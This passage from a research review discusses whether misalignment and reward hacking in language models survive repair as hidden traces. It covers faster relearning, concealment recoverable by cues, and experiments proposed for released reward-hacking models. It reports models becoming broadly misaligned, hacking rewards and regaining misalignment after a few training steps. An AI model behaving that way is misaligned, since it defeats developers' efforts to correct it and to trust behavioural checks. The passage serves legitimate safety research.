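Fast relearning can also occur with things nobody would call a disposition, such as a language. In *Lost but not erased* (2026), speech models that had switched from one language to another relearned the first in 14.3% fewer steps than models with no earlier training on it. Relearning also depends on surface form. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) made models forget specific information and then trained them on related texts. The information came back most strongly when those texts had the same sentence structure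 as the forgotten ones, and was almost fully restored after about 24 steps. Huang and colleagues' third stage used the same kind of text as the first, so familiarity with its form could explain part of the faster relearning.

One way to separate these possibilities is to teach the behaviour again with different material. For example, researchers could use insecure code to train two models, one that had once learned misaligned medical advice and one that had never been misaligned. If the first became broadly misaligned sooner, the trace would have to be more general than the wording or subject of its original examples.

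Trying cues on the model is a more direct test and needs no training. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes concealment, where a prompt or trigger can recover a capability, from erasure, where only further training can. Misalignment that returns with a cue counts as concealed, and it is reasonable to call it a surviving disposition, or at least a conditional one. Huang and colleagues matched their models only on average scores for ordinary prompts, so their checkpoints could have responded to cues differently from the base model. Trying some cues would have shown whether the trace affected behaviour as well as learning.

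Some evidence suggests that repairing a model can remove much of the internal activity behind a behaviour, as well as change its answers. When Wang and colleagues retrained their insecure-code model on secure code, the internal features that had contributed most to its misalignment became less active. This doesn't rule out a remaining difference in how fast the model would relearn the behaviour.

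A trace that affects only how quickly a model relearns a behaviour doesn't change what the model does unless someone trains it again. It matters a good deal if a developer repairs a model and then resumes RL, or releases the weights for others to fine-tune. Huang and colleagues found that a few steps of training on bad advice could bring back the full misalignment after a repair, and they advise against judging alignment by behaviour alone.

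None of these experiments reversed a disposition that came from RL. Huang and colleagues used only SFT, on models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Ji and colleagues also tried DPO for the reversal and tested one 72-billion-parameter model, but they always used SFT for the first stage. Glass and colleagues edited the weights by hand, and Luo and colleagues used SFT on mostly tiny models.

RL can strengthen only what the model already does at least occasionally, so it could make traces matter more or less. Knowing how to cheat might do little to speed relearning if the model almost never tries it, but a small remaining probability of cheating could speed relearning considerably.

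Researchers could test this on the reward-hacking models that Golechha and colleagues released. They could average one copy of a model with earlier weights and retrain another until both copies' hacking rates matched the starting checkpoint's, then put both copies and the starting checkpoint through the same flawed RL environment. They would have to match the models on the calculated probability of hacking rather than on a count of sampled answers.
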